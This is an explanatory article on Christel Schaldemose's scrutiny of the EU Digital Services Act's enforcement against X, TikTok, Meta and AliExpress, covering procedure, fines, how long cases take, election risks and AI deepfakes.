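# Christel Schaldemose on enforcing the Digital Services Act against X, TikTok and Meta

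## Schaldemose's role and how the Digital Services Act is enforced

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union regulation that sets duties for online services such as marketplaces, app stores and social networks, with the heaviest duties for the largest. A platform that removes a user's post must explain why and offer an appeal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the harm their services may do to society, for instance to elections or children's health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law against those platforms and can fine them.

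Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, led the European Parliament's side of the negotiations on the Digital Services Act. She has sat in Parliament since October 2006. Politiken's *Hun bruger hammeren til at få styr på sine kolleger* (2026), a portrait for her twentieth anniversary there, presents her as the one who takes on the Americans over tech.

She is also one of Parliament's fourteen vice-presidents. Members elected her in July 2024 with 378 votes, according to Agence Europe's *Cordon sanitaire prevents Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations groups*, and she still held the post on 24 November 2026, when B.T.'s *Schaldemose er klar til debat med EU-socialdemokrater om migration* quoted her as vice-president. The current term runs until January 2027, when the line-up may change, as European Newsroom noted. The post has little to do with the DSA. Her official profile,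 the European Parliament's *Christel Schaldemose*, lists duties such as standing in for the president at G7, G20 and Nordic meetings and chairing an internal group on Parliament's own digital systems and cybersecurity. Her formal role in following the DSA comes from chairing a separate, small working group.

### How the law came about and when it took effect

Schaldemose described the negotiations to an American audience on 26 February 2025, in a talk at a Washington think tank published as CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator* (2025). The Commission proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, where the ministers of the 27 member states sit, each settle a position and then bargain over the final text. "We did it in a record time," she said. (It felt different from the inside. On 28 February 2022, according to Agence Europe, she told colleagues: "Things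 are moving very slowly.")

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which predates Facebook, exempted platforms from liability for what their users posted, on certain conditions. The DSA keeps that exemption and adds duties about how companies run their services. According to Schaldemose, platforms are accountable for what they do with users' posts, above all for the algorithms that determine who sees them, even though they are not liable for the posts themselves.

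The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2065* (2022), but its duties took effect in stages. The Commission had powers over the largest platforms from that day, and platforms had three months to publish their user numbers. The Commission designated Facebook and Instagram on 25 April 2023, as SCL's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram* (2024) reports. The heavier duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so they first applied to the initial group of platforms in late August 2023. The DSA has applied in full, including to smaller services, since 17 February 2024.

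The working group of Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) first met on 21 March 2023, before any platform had been through this process. Schaldemose chaired the meeting, and Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, attended. Six days later, she told IMCO that the Commission was still trying to recruit its teams and that she would rather hold the next meeting in September, when the very large platforms would be known. Mangin's *Christel Schaldemose updates European Parliament after first meeting of working group* quotes her as being "confident about the future developments".

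The group resembles one that IMCO's coordinators had set up in September 2022 for the Digital Markets Act, a sister law on competition. In both, the member who negotiated the law for Parliament chairs the group, which checks how the Commission applies it. The European Parliament's *Working Group on the Implementation of the Digital Services Act*, a page on a meeting of 4 February 2026, lists Schaldemose as chair with nine other members, three of them from the committees on civil liberties, industry and legal affairs.

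### From designation to decision

Under Article 56 of the adopted Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, only the Commission enforces the special duties of very large platforms, including everything on systemic risk. It shares enforcement of their ordinary duties, such as handling complaints, with the country where the company has its European seat. That country may act as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Mangin's report of the first briefing is therefore slightly too broad when it gives the Commission "exclusive competence" for these platforms.

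Enforcement begins with counting users. Every six months platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, and the Commission designates those with 45 million or more as *very large online platforms*. The same rules apply to very large search engines. If the Commission relies on other figures, or has had to ask for more, the company gets 10 working days to comment. A company can also challenge its designation in court. Zalando and Amazon both did, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's running summary of the Act. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine. A company leaves the list after a full year below the threshold.

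Once designated, the platform has to assess its *systemic risks*. Article 34 names four groups of them:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, among them freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

The company does this assessment itself. The first is due on the day its duties begin and the next within a year, and the company must do an extra one before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must keep the supporting documents for three years and pay for an independent audit every year.

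If the assessment identifies a risk, the platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it, which is called *risk mitigation*. Article 35 lists eleven kinds of measure, from changing the recommendation algorithm to marking deepfakes, and leaves the choice to the company. Schaldemose calls this an arm's-length principle. The article sets no deadline for putting the measures in place.

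If the Commission doubts that a platform is complying, it usually starts by requesting information. A company can ignore a *simple request* without risking a fine, but it can be fined for giving false or misleading information. A request *by decision* is compulsory. A company that doesn't answer can face a fine and daily penalties, though it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission sets the deadline, which only has to be "reasonable". It can also inspect offices and order a company to open up its databases and explain its algorithms, all before opening a case. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the investigation into X, found the process "substantially opaque" because so few of the legal documents are public.

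The next step is to open *formal proceedings*, which are an in-depth investigation and do not establish a breach. The Commission may open them when it suspects an infringement, but it is not required to. Once they are open, national regulators no longer handle the matter, and the Commission can order interim measures based on an initial review of the evidence if users face urgent and serious damage.

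If the investigation points to a breach, the Commission sends the company its *preliminary findings* and the remedies it is considering. The company may consult the case file, except for confidential and internal documents, and must have at least 14 days to reply. The Commission can base its final decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer, so if investigators find a new problem late in the process, they must first put it to the company.

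A case can then end in several ways. The company may offer *commitments* at any point. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes that part of the case without a fine, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied misleading information. If the Commission accepts no commitments and finds a breach, it must adopt a *non-compliance decision*, as it first did against X in December 2025. The decision orders the company to comply within a set period and may impose a fine. A company that breached the systemic-risk duties must also submit an action plan that includes an independent audit. If the Commission finds no breach, it must close the investigation by a formal decision.

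According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under Digital Services Act* (2024), the law sets no deadline for the Commission to finish formal proceedings, and their length depends on the complexity of the case, the company's cooperation and its use of its rights of defence. The regulation does set deadlines for other steps. National regulators have three months to finish a joint investigation, unless they agree otherwise. The board of national regulators has one month to give its opinion on a platform's action plan, and the Commission then has one month to rule on it. The only limit on the investigation itself is that the power to fine lapses after five years, counted from the end of the infringement if it is a continuing one. Each request for information restarts that count, up to a maximum of ten years, not including time spent in court.

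The Digital Services Act, which Schaldemose helped to negotiate, sets no deadline for the Commission to complete an investigation. Those who complain that the Commission is slow, including Schaldemose, therefore cannot say that it has missed a legal deadline in an open investigation.

### The penalties

Under Article 74, a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the regulation can be fined an amount "not exceeding 6 % of its total worldwide annual turnover" in the preceding financial year. The same ceiling applies if it breaks a binding commitment or defies interim measures. The ceiling is 1% for giving false answers or refusing an inspection.

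Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $200.966 billion for 2025 (Meta, 2026). Six per cent of that, about $12.06 billion, is the most the Commission could fine it in a single decision taken in 2026, if the group's whole revenue counts as the turnover. The Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement when it sets a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

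*Periodic penalty payments* are a separate tool for forcing a company to do something it is still refusing to do, such as carrying out a decision. Article 76 allows daily payments "not exceeding 5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which can be read in two ways. Peers takes this to mean 5% of annual turnover for every day of delay. For Meta that would be about $10 billion a day, so the penalty for a two-day delay would exceed the largest possible fine for the breach itself. The other reading applies "average daily" to turnover as well as income, and gives about $27.5 million a day. This second reading is much more plausible, and it is also supported by Article 52, which covers the penalties that member states impose and uses the phrase "average daily worldwide turnover or income".

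Suspending the service is the last resort, and the Commission cannot do this itself. It must first exhaust its other powers, and the infringement must persist and cause serious harm. It then invites comments for at least 14 working days and asks the regulator in the company's home country (Ireland for Meta) to act. That regulator first demands an action plan from the company's management. It can ask a court to restrict access to the service only if this fails and the infringement is a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court may allow extensions. The threshold is narrower than Peers's summary of it as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content, since most illegal content threatens nobody's life. Schaldemose said in Washington in 2025, "We haven't banned any platform in Europe."

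### What Parliament can do

Parliament cannot open a case, demand documents from a platform or set a fine. A national regulator that suspects a very large platform of a breach can send the Commission a reasoned request to investigate, but the DSA gives Parliament no such right.

The European Parliament has formal powers over the DSA's rules but not over individual enforcement cases. It can block some of the secondary legislation the Commission uses to fill in details, such as the method for counting users, and can withdraw the Commission's power to make it. Parliament also receives the Commission's evaluations of the law, the first full one of which is due by November 2027 and must cover how well enforcement works.

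That leaves Parliament with ordinary scrutiny. IMCO held a public hearing on DSA enforcement on 18 March 2025 and invited the Commission, national authorities, platforms, researchers and consumer groups. Members can also pass resolutions, which do not bind the Commission. Table.Media's *DMA* (2026) reports that IMCO used one in March 2026 to call for faster action under the Digital Markets Act. The working group meets in private, and its chair reports back to the committee. On 16 December 2025 its members questioned Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, about the state of enforcement. On 4 February 2026 they met the Commission, the Irish regulator and Meta to discuss whether Meta's special accounts for teenagers do enough to protect them. The members "remained unconvinced", but this placed no legal obligation on Meta.

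Schaldemose's influence is therefore political. She can make the Commission account for its priorities, with the authority of having negotiated the text, but she depends on others being willing to attend and talk. Twitter and TikTok were invited to IMCO's discussion of the DSA in March 2023 but did not attend, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2023). The Commission does answer members' written questions, within limits. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, assured one member that the open investigations were a priority but declined to comment on their findings, which stay confidential while a case is running.

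## Her pressure on the Commission to act faster

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to the White House, the European Parliament debated for more than three hours how the Commission was applying the DSA. Earlier that month, X's owner, Elon Musk, had interviewed the leader of the far-right Alternative for Germany on the platform ahead of a German election. After the debate, Schaldemose told reporters that the Commission had been "too slow" to act against platforms, including X, and had not prepared enough resources to supervise them, according to The Journal's *European Commission criticised over lack of action taken against Elon Musk's X*. She acknowledged that the commissioners "only entered power on 1 December" but said she still wanted "to be tough" and that "we need to see action".

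The allowance is reasonable for Henna Virkkunen, who had been in the job for seven weeks, but less so for the Commission as an institution, which had held its powers over the largest platforms since November 2022. It had opened its case against X on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*), and thirteen months later it had not adopted a non-compliance decision against any company. Staffing was already a concern in March 2023, when Schaldemose told IMCO that the Commission was still recruiting.

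Other members went further than Schaldemose. Iratxe García Pérez, who leads Schaldemose's Socialist group, called the Commission's inaction "complicity", according to Agence Europe's *Faced with excesses of Elon Musk and X, MEPs condemn Commission’s inaction*. Nicola Procaccini, co-president of the conservative ECR group, replied that the left had seen no need for such debates while it dominated social networks. That objection has some force against members who wanted the Commission to act because of Musk's politics, but less against Schaldemose's complaint about time and staff, which would apply whatever a platform's politics.

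Kroet reports in *EU tech chief defends Commission's digital enforcement in face of criticism* that Virkkunen told Parliament enforcement had to be strong and timely but also produce "decisions that stand in court". She planned to raise the number of staff working on the DSA to 200, partly accepting Schaldemose's point about resources.

IMCO returned to the subject at its hearing of 18 March 2025. Jahangir's (2025) summary of the discussion in *DSA Report Card* records no remark by Schaldemose. Prabhat Agarwal, who leads DSA enforcement at the Commission, told the committee that enforcement was expanding, not slowing down. He credited the law with "gigantic changes in child protections". He also said that "every company has made a good effort" in the first risk assessments, though he wanted more quality and detail.

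### How long the cases have taken

The X case is the best test of the charge because part of it has gone from the opening of proceedings to a fine. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024, about seven months after opening proceedings. It reached a decision about 17 months later, fining X €120 million on 5 December 2025.

Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, sets out the three grounds:

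- X sold a blue checkmark that made accounts look verified, and so exposed users to scams and impersonation.
- Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and left out information that researchers need, such as who had paid.
- Its terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data independently, and its official route to the data put further hurdles in their way.

Much of this was public, including the checkmark and the terms of service, and the Commission did not have to analyse an algorithm to judge them. The company had a right to see the file and reply, which takes time, but it's hard to see why establishing the facts would take 17 months. On this part of the case, Schaldemose's complaint that the Commission was "too slow" looks justified.

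The decision gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and researchers' access. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's measures in mid-July 2026. That was seven months after the fine and almost 31 months after the case began, and X still had to carry out the measures.

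The investigation into illegal content and the manipulation of information, the part of the case closest to what members were angry about in January 2025, was still open when the Commission fined X. On 26 January 2026, 25 months into the case, the Commission widened its investigation of X's recommender systems, the algorithms that select what users see, and opened a separate investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot built into X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

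The Commission has issued at least eight sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, all of them after Schaldemose's remarks. It does not appear to have followed any of them with a non-compliance decision.

| Company and subject | Preliminary findings | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: advertising archive | May 2025 | Closed by binding commitments on 5 December 2025, about 7 months later |
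| TikTok: researchers' access to data | 24 October 2025 | Open for 13 months |
| Meta: researchers' access, reporting of illegal content | 24 October 2025 | Open for 13 months |
| TikTok: addictive design | 6 February 2026 | Open for 10 months |
| Meta: addictive design | 10 July 2026 | Open for almost 5 months |
| TikTok: safety of minors' accounts | 24 July 2026 | Open for 4 months |
| TikTok: "For You" feed | 6 November 2026 | Open for 1 month |
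| Meta: scam advertisements | 3 December 2026 | Just issued |

The one closed item concerned TikTok's advertising archive, and X had breached the same duty with its own. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that TikTok agreed to show advertisements in full, including their links, and to update the archive within 24 hours. TikTok has up to 12 months to make the changes, with the last due in December 2026.

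In its October 2025 findings, the Commission accused TikTok and Meta of making it hard for researchers to obtain public data. It also accused Meta of adding unnecessary steps and confusing or discouraging designs to the process for reporting illegal content. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its reporting, appeal and data tools, according to Giannetti (2025) in *TikTok and Meta in EU crosshairs over DSA violations*.

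In 2026 the Commission turned to the design of the services. Its February findings against TikTok centred on infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos and may put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this depiction "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). In July the Commission issued findings on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook and on minors' accounts at TikTok. Chapman, in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (2026), thought the month might prove a turning point for the law. In September, European lawmakers still demanded that the Commission force Meta to change its "addictive" design, according to AFP's *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children* (2026).

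The November findings concern a risk that Schaldemose had already described. In her February 2025 interview in Washington, published by CSIS, she talked about young people who search for healthy food and end up "in a rabbit hole only hearing about, you know, anorexia". Her example came from what the whistleblower Frances Haugen had revealed about Facebook. Twenty months later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described the same mechanism at TikTok: the more a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

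No public comment by Schaldemose on the findings against TikTok and Meta has come to light, in English or Danish.

The Commission now produces findings far more often than it did when she complained, but individual cases have not become shorter. X received its first preliminary findings after seven months. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took about 18 months to issue the findings of October 2025 and about 31 to issue those on scam advertisements. The difference must be partly due to the subject matter, since a misleading checkmark is easier to prove than a poor assessment of risk.

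Still, delay can do harm, as the scam case suggests. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of deceptive advertisements and billions of views in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. According to the Commission, this risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If that is right, Agarwal's verdict on the first round was too kind, and challenging those early reports sooner could have kept some people from losing their savings.

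### Too few staff, or too much procedure?

Schaldemose blamed a lack of resources. Agarwal gave a different explanation at an IMCO hearing on 26 January 2026, the day the Grok investigation opened. He said cases take long because companies and their lawyers fight the Commission over process. In the Grok matter, he said, nobody was disputing whether the images were illegal. The dispute was over "whether we have used the right procedural vehicles", as quoted by Andrews, in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. The Commission had learned ways to move faster, he added, but he could not promise a date. (Andrews quotes other members at the hearing, and not Schaldemose.)

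The Commission has reason to worry about procedure. In September 2025 an EU court ruled for TikTok and Meta, holding that the Commission had erred in applying the DSA, according to the outlet that published Giannetti. That dispute was about the fee platforms pay for their own supervision, and no finding of harm depended on it. X and Musk have each asked the same court, the EU's General Court, to annul the fine on X, and the American government has applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that it was "ready to defend our position in court", as quoted in Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). If the judges annulled the decision over a procedural mistake, two years of work would be lost.

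The two explanations are compatible. A larger team could answer procedural objections while continuing to work on the evidence, and could run more cases at once, which is roughly what has happened since mid-2025. But it would still have to give each company time to read the file and respond. Schaldemose's remedy would therefore probably do more to increase the number of cases than to shorten each one. It is unclear whether the Commission reached 200 staff, and whether they account for the burst of findings in 2026.

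The Commission's slowness is hardest to defend in the case of Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used the chatbot to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed by then mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation had still produced no outcome on 3 December 2026, ten months after it opened. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot get results here, where the illegality is clearest, they can hardly expect to do so on disinformation or addictive design.

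The argument is good but slightly wrong about where the difficulty lies. The Commission has to prove that X failed in its duties to assess and reduce the risk, including the extra assessment due before a risky launch, but it does not have to prove that the images were illegal. X could argue that Grok is a separate service that its reports did not have to cover. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Until a decision settles the point, other companies can try the same defence.

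A DSA investigation is poorly suited to removing a particular image. Agarwal told IMCO that national authorities can order removal under Article 9 and that platforms can act on such orders within hours. Before it opened the case, the Commission had also asked for safeguards to reduce the number of images. The Commission's slowness therefore matters most for the systemic question of whether X may release such a tool first and consider the risks later.

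### Big fines as the "best tool"

Schaldemose's push for speed rests on her view that heavy fines change companies' behaviour. In the Washington interview, she told CSIS that big fines are "our best tool" and that a fine should be so large that a company does better by complying. She said the negotiators "really wanted to have heavy fines" and took the idea from the United States.

Schaldemose admitted that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had produced "some huge fines" without having the impact she wanted. She hoped the DSA would do better but didn't explain why it should. If large fines failed under the GDPR, size alone isn't enough to make them work. A company considering a breach will also weigh how likely the regulator is to act and how many years it can profit first. A €100 million fine with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of €50 million, and less if it is five years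 away. Schaldemose didn't make this calculation in the interview, but it supports her call for faster enforcement, because delay weakens the tool she considers best.

Schaldemose called a ban "a very theoretical option" and a "last, last, last resort" that needs a court's approval. She also said the EU would not ban platforms, "at least not American platforms". She presumably added that qualification for her American audience, since the DSA does not distinguish between American platforms and others.

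Two of her Socialist colleagues took a harder line that spring. In the S&D Group's *No surrender to tech oligarchs*, Alex Agius Saliba of Malta and Laura Ballarín Cereza of Spain, the group's coordinator on IMCO, urged Virkkunen to conclude the X, TikTok and Meta investigations rapidly. If those platforms did not follow the rules and were damaging citizens, they wrote, "we need to consider a full suspension", as had happened in Brazil. They also called for a European social media platform to fill the gap. Schaldemose's position is closer to the text of the law, which lets a court restrict access only over offences that threaten people's life or safety, so ordinary defiance of the Commission would not be enough.

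That leaves fines, but the one on X does not fit her theory well. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called it "lower-than-expected" and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's wider business empire. According to Eunews (2025), officials in Brussels said they had considered the nature of the infringements, not total turnover, and that the DSA requires "proportional fines" instead of percentages. The restriction on researchers' access accounted for €40 million of the €120 million fine. A fine of that size reaches the 6% ceiling only for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. By Chapman's figure, Meta takes in about $650 million a day, so it would earn the same amount in roughly five hours.

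The Commission's method is lawful, since the 6% is only a maximum. But in Washington, Schaldemose described fines large enough to make violations unprofitable, and a fine proportionate to the violation may not be that large. No reaction from her to the X decision has come to light, so it is unknown whether she thought €120 million was enough.

The fine on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress is closer to her idea. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the biggest DSA penalty until then, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026). The fine was more than four and a half times X's, and it punished a failure to assess and reduce systemic risk, whereas X was fined for deceptive design and lack of transparency. The AliExpress case was also slow, taking 28 months from its opening in March 2024.

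TikTok's case, which ended without a fine, may be better evidence for the theory. The Commission accepted TikTok's promise to repair its advertising archive on the same day it fined X, partly over X's archive. TikTok had changed course within seven months of the preliminary findings, and the prospect of a fine may well have helped. Even so, the possible 6% fine had been in the law all along and had not prevented the alleged breach.

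Chapman doubts that fines alone will be enough. Technology companies have paid them for a decade without fundamentally changing their business, and Chapman wants the Commission to specify safer designs, set measurable targets and send in independent monitors. AliExpress has already accepted a similar monitor, a "Monitoring Trustee", as part of its commitments in June 2025. Chapman's remedy would be uncomfortable for Schaldemose, because she defends the DSA on the ground that it leaves companies free to choose how they reduce a risk, and more precise design requirements would leave them less of that freedom.

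## What she says platforms owe elections and public debate

Schaldemose defends the companies' freedom to choose their own remedies by distinguishing between hosting a post, for which a platform is not liable, and distributing it, for which it is accountable. Suppose someone publishes a false but lawful claim about a candidate. The platform does nothing wrong by hosting it. But if its algorithm shows the claim to two million people because angry replies keep them scrolling, the company is responsible for that and has to consider the effect on the election.

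In her Washington interview with CSIS, she objected to a business model in which the ruder a post is, the further it spreads. She said people may talk that way if they like, but if the model itself endangers democracy, the platform has to reduce the risk.

The two halves overlap a little. A platform can lose its protection for an illegal post if someone notifies it and it does nothing. Accountability means that a company has to know what its ranking does and deal with the serious harm. It can't mean that the company must amplify nothing, because every feed favours somebody. Even a purely chronological feed favours people who post all day.

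### The arm's-length principle

Under Schaldemose's "arm's length" principle, the company assesses the risk and chooses the remedy, and the Commission judges whether the remedy is good enough. In her example of young women whose searches for healthy food lead to anorexia content, the duty would arise only if there were a pattern affecting "many of them". The company could then, for instance, give less weight to viewing time on such videos or break up long runs of them. The videos could stay online, but Schaldemose insisted that the platform not recommend them to young people, so in this example the company could choose only how to achieve that result.

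The Commission judged the remedies for almost the same problem in its preliminary findings of November 2026 on TikTok's "For You" feed. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the risks, but investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The findings are provisional. They concern how the feed behaves, so the Commission did not have to rule on any single video.

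The DSA prescribes some measures rather than leaving every decision to the company. For example, Peers notes that the largest platforms must offer the option of a feed that isn't based on profiling. The arm's-length principle applies to the risks for which lawmakers did not prescribe an answer, and disinformation is the most disputed of these.

### Meta, X and the end of fact-checking

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop fact-checking, starting in the United States. Under the old programme, outside organisations rated posts, and Meta labelled those rated false and showed them to fewer people. Zuckerberg wanted to replace it with community notes, a method X already used.

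With community notes, volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful; a simple majority isn't enough. X's published method treats each rating as a sum of four parts: an overall average, how generous the rater generally is, how helpful the note generally is, and how well the note matches the rater's viewpoint. Only the note's general helpfulness counts towards publication. If a hundred people from one political camp praise a note and the other camp rejects it, the method attributes the praise to shared viewpoint and the note stays hidden. This makes it hard for one side to control which notes appear, but agreement takes time, and a correct note on a divisive subject may never appear.

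Schaldemose told CSIS that the DSA does not oblige anyone to check facts. She called fact-checking "a very good tool" and said that a company that drops it must use other things with "the same kind of impact". She wanted to see what Meta's replacement for fact-checking achieved before calling the change a huge problem. She was noncommittal about community notes, saying "we will see how that will work."

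This answer is more patient than her complaint five weeks earlier that the Commission was "too slow". The two positions are compatible, since a regulator can hardly judge a measure before a company has tried it. But replacing fact-checkers across the EU would probably be a big enough change that Meta would have to do an extra risk assessment first, rather than just study the results afterwards. It is unclear whether Meta has made the switch there.

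Meta had also signed the EU's disinformation code, a set of commitments on issues such as fake accounts, political advertising and cooperation with fact-checkers. When Schaldemose spoke, the code was voluntary and not formally part of the DSA. She said that signing made Meta "kind of obliged", but that the company could withdraw. On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the DSA. Joining is still voluntary, but the independent auditors that the largest platforms must hire now also check whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission can treat participation as one sign, though not proof, that a company is reducing its risks. It can also take into account an unexplained refusal to participate.

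X left the code in 2023, after Musk bought the company. Schaldemose responded that Musk is "still obliged to make impact assessments", and that if community notes are not enough, X "will have to do other things". She is right that leaving the code did not change X's legal duties, though X lost one convenient way to show compliance.

The Commission may be less hands-off in a crisis. In August 2026 a false rumour spread on social media that the border at Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa, was open. Tens of thousands of people rushed there, and some died. The EU responded by telling Meta and TikTok to increase their monitoring and fact-checking, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026). Schaldemose had said the EU does not ask for fact-checking. Such a request doesn't bind a company unless the Commission turns it into a formal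 decision, but a company under investigation may not feel free to ignore it.

### The Romanian election

Romania is the main test of the principle in an election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the presidential vote with 22.95%, helped by a strong following on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court validated the result, then annulled the vote under Romanian election law on 6 December, after the publication of intelligence files alleging a Russian operation on social media. The allegations included payments of $381,000 to TikTok influencers who promoted Georgescu, according to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*.

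IMCO questioned two TikTok executives on 3 December, between those two rulings. They said TikTok banned political advertising and had 95 Romanian-language moderators, more than any other platform. In *Lawmakers keep TikTok on watch after clashes over role in Romanian election*, Kroet (2024) reports that members asked for the company's election rulebook and for insight into its algorithms. Schaldemose's Socialist colleague Ballarín Cereza complained of "zero self-criticism". In *Romania’s elections “TikTokgate” continues*, Morucci (2024) reports that TikTok denied favouring Georgescu and that some members took its side, arguing that the result simply expressed the voters' will. The press accounts of the hearing quote several members but not Schaldemose.

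TikTok had already assured the Romanian authorities in a letter that it had found no covert influence operation in the preceding weeks. In 2025 it disclosed that in December 2024 a network of 27,217 accounts had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments promoting Georgescu and the party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The letter may still have been accurate, because the network may have become active or visible only later. But a company's assurance in the middle of a campaign is weak evidence, and the arm's-length principle begins with the company's own assessment.

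The Commission moved quickly at first. It requested information on 29 November, ordered TikTok to preserve documents on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. According to Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, the Commission is investigating whether people could manipulate the recommendation system through fake or automated accounts, how TikTok handled paid political content, and whether it took enough account of the election's regional and linguistic features. An experiment by the campaign group Global Witness found that the "For You" feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival, Elena Lasconi. Albert notes that this could have come from manipulation or from what users chose to watch.

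Kroet reports in *TikTok made changes ahead of re-run of Romanian election* that Virkkunen told IMCO about changes TikTok had made before the May 2025 rerun. It had improved the detection and labelling of political accounts and added 120 experts to its Romanian election task force. Virkkunen presented this as an example of the DSA working, and it does show that opening a case can change a company's behaviour without a fine. But the number of experts doesn't measure how much manipulation they stopped, and nobody appears to have published evidence of that. The rerun also differed from the original election because the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing.

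The case has slowed down. On 8 October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok and that more could come from other European elections, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Almost two years after the proceedings opened, the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings on the election. Romania Insider quoted Dan Barna, a Romanian member of Parliament, complaining in January that Europe needs "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings".

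Barna raises a serious objection to Schaldemose's principle. If a feed harms teenagers, the company can try a remedy, measure its effect and try another. But an election happens once, and by the time the Commission has judged the remedy, the winner has taken office. The principle can work for elections only if most of the testing happens before the vote.

It also covers one company at a time, but the Romanian campaign ran on more than one platform. Albert cites investigations that found similar influence campaigns on Meta's services. They also found that organisers used Telegram to send volunteers material and instructions to personalise it before posting. Telegram was not a designated very large platform, so it had no duty to assess such risks.

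### Musk and the German election

Musk interviewed Alice Weidel, co-leader of Alternative for Germany (AfD), on X on 9 January 2025, six weeks before the German election. He told listeners that only the AfD could save Germany. *Musk insists* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that about 200,000 people watched, a small share of Musk's 210 million followers.

Schaldemose's distinction between speech and its amplification fits this case well. Musk may support a party, and an interview with a candidate is lawful speech. The DSA matters only if X used its systems to give that speech reach it would not otherwise have had. DW's *EU regulators take a hard look at Elon Musk and X* (2025) likewise reported that X could face penalties if investigators found that Musk had manipulated the algorithm to influence voters. De La Feld reports that the Commission had "two or three" staff analyse the system behind the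 livestream. The Commission's wider investigation of X's recommendations is still open.

No remark by Schaldemose about the livestream or the AfD has come to light.

### AI fakes and the Democracy Shield

Schaldemose was more worried about fakes made with AI. She told CSIS that they had become so easy to make and so convincing that people cannot tell they are untrue, and that democracy depends on trust. She agreed when her interviewer raised the "liar's dividend", where a politician can dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake, and feared that people would end up "not trusting anything, not even the right things".

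She doesn't object to AI-generated pictures as long as people know what they are. Parliament has a tool that lets its members check whether a photo is fake, and she wanted platforms to do their part by labelling deepfakes. The European Commission has since proposed, in its draft election guidelines of November 2026, that platforms label deepfakes clearly, keep the label when users share them, and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates (*Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*).

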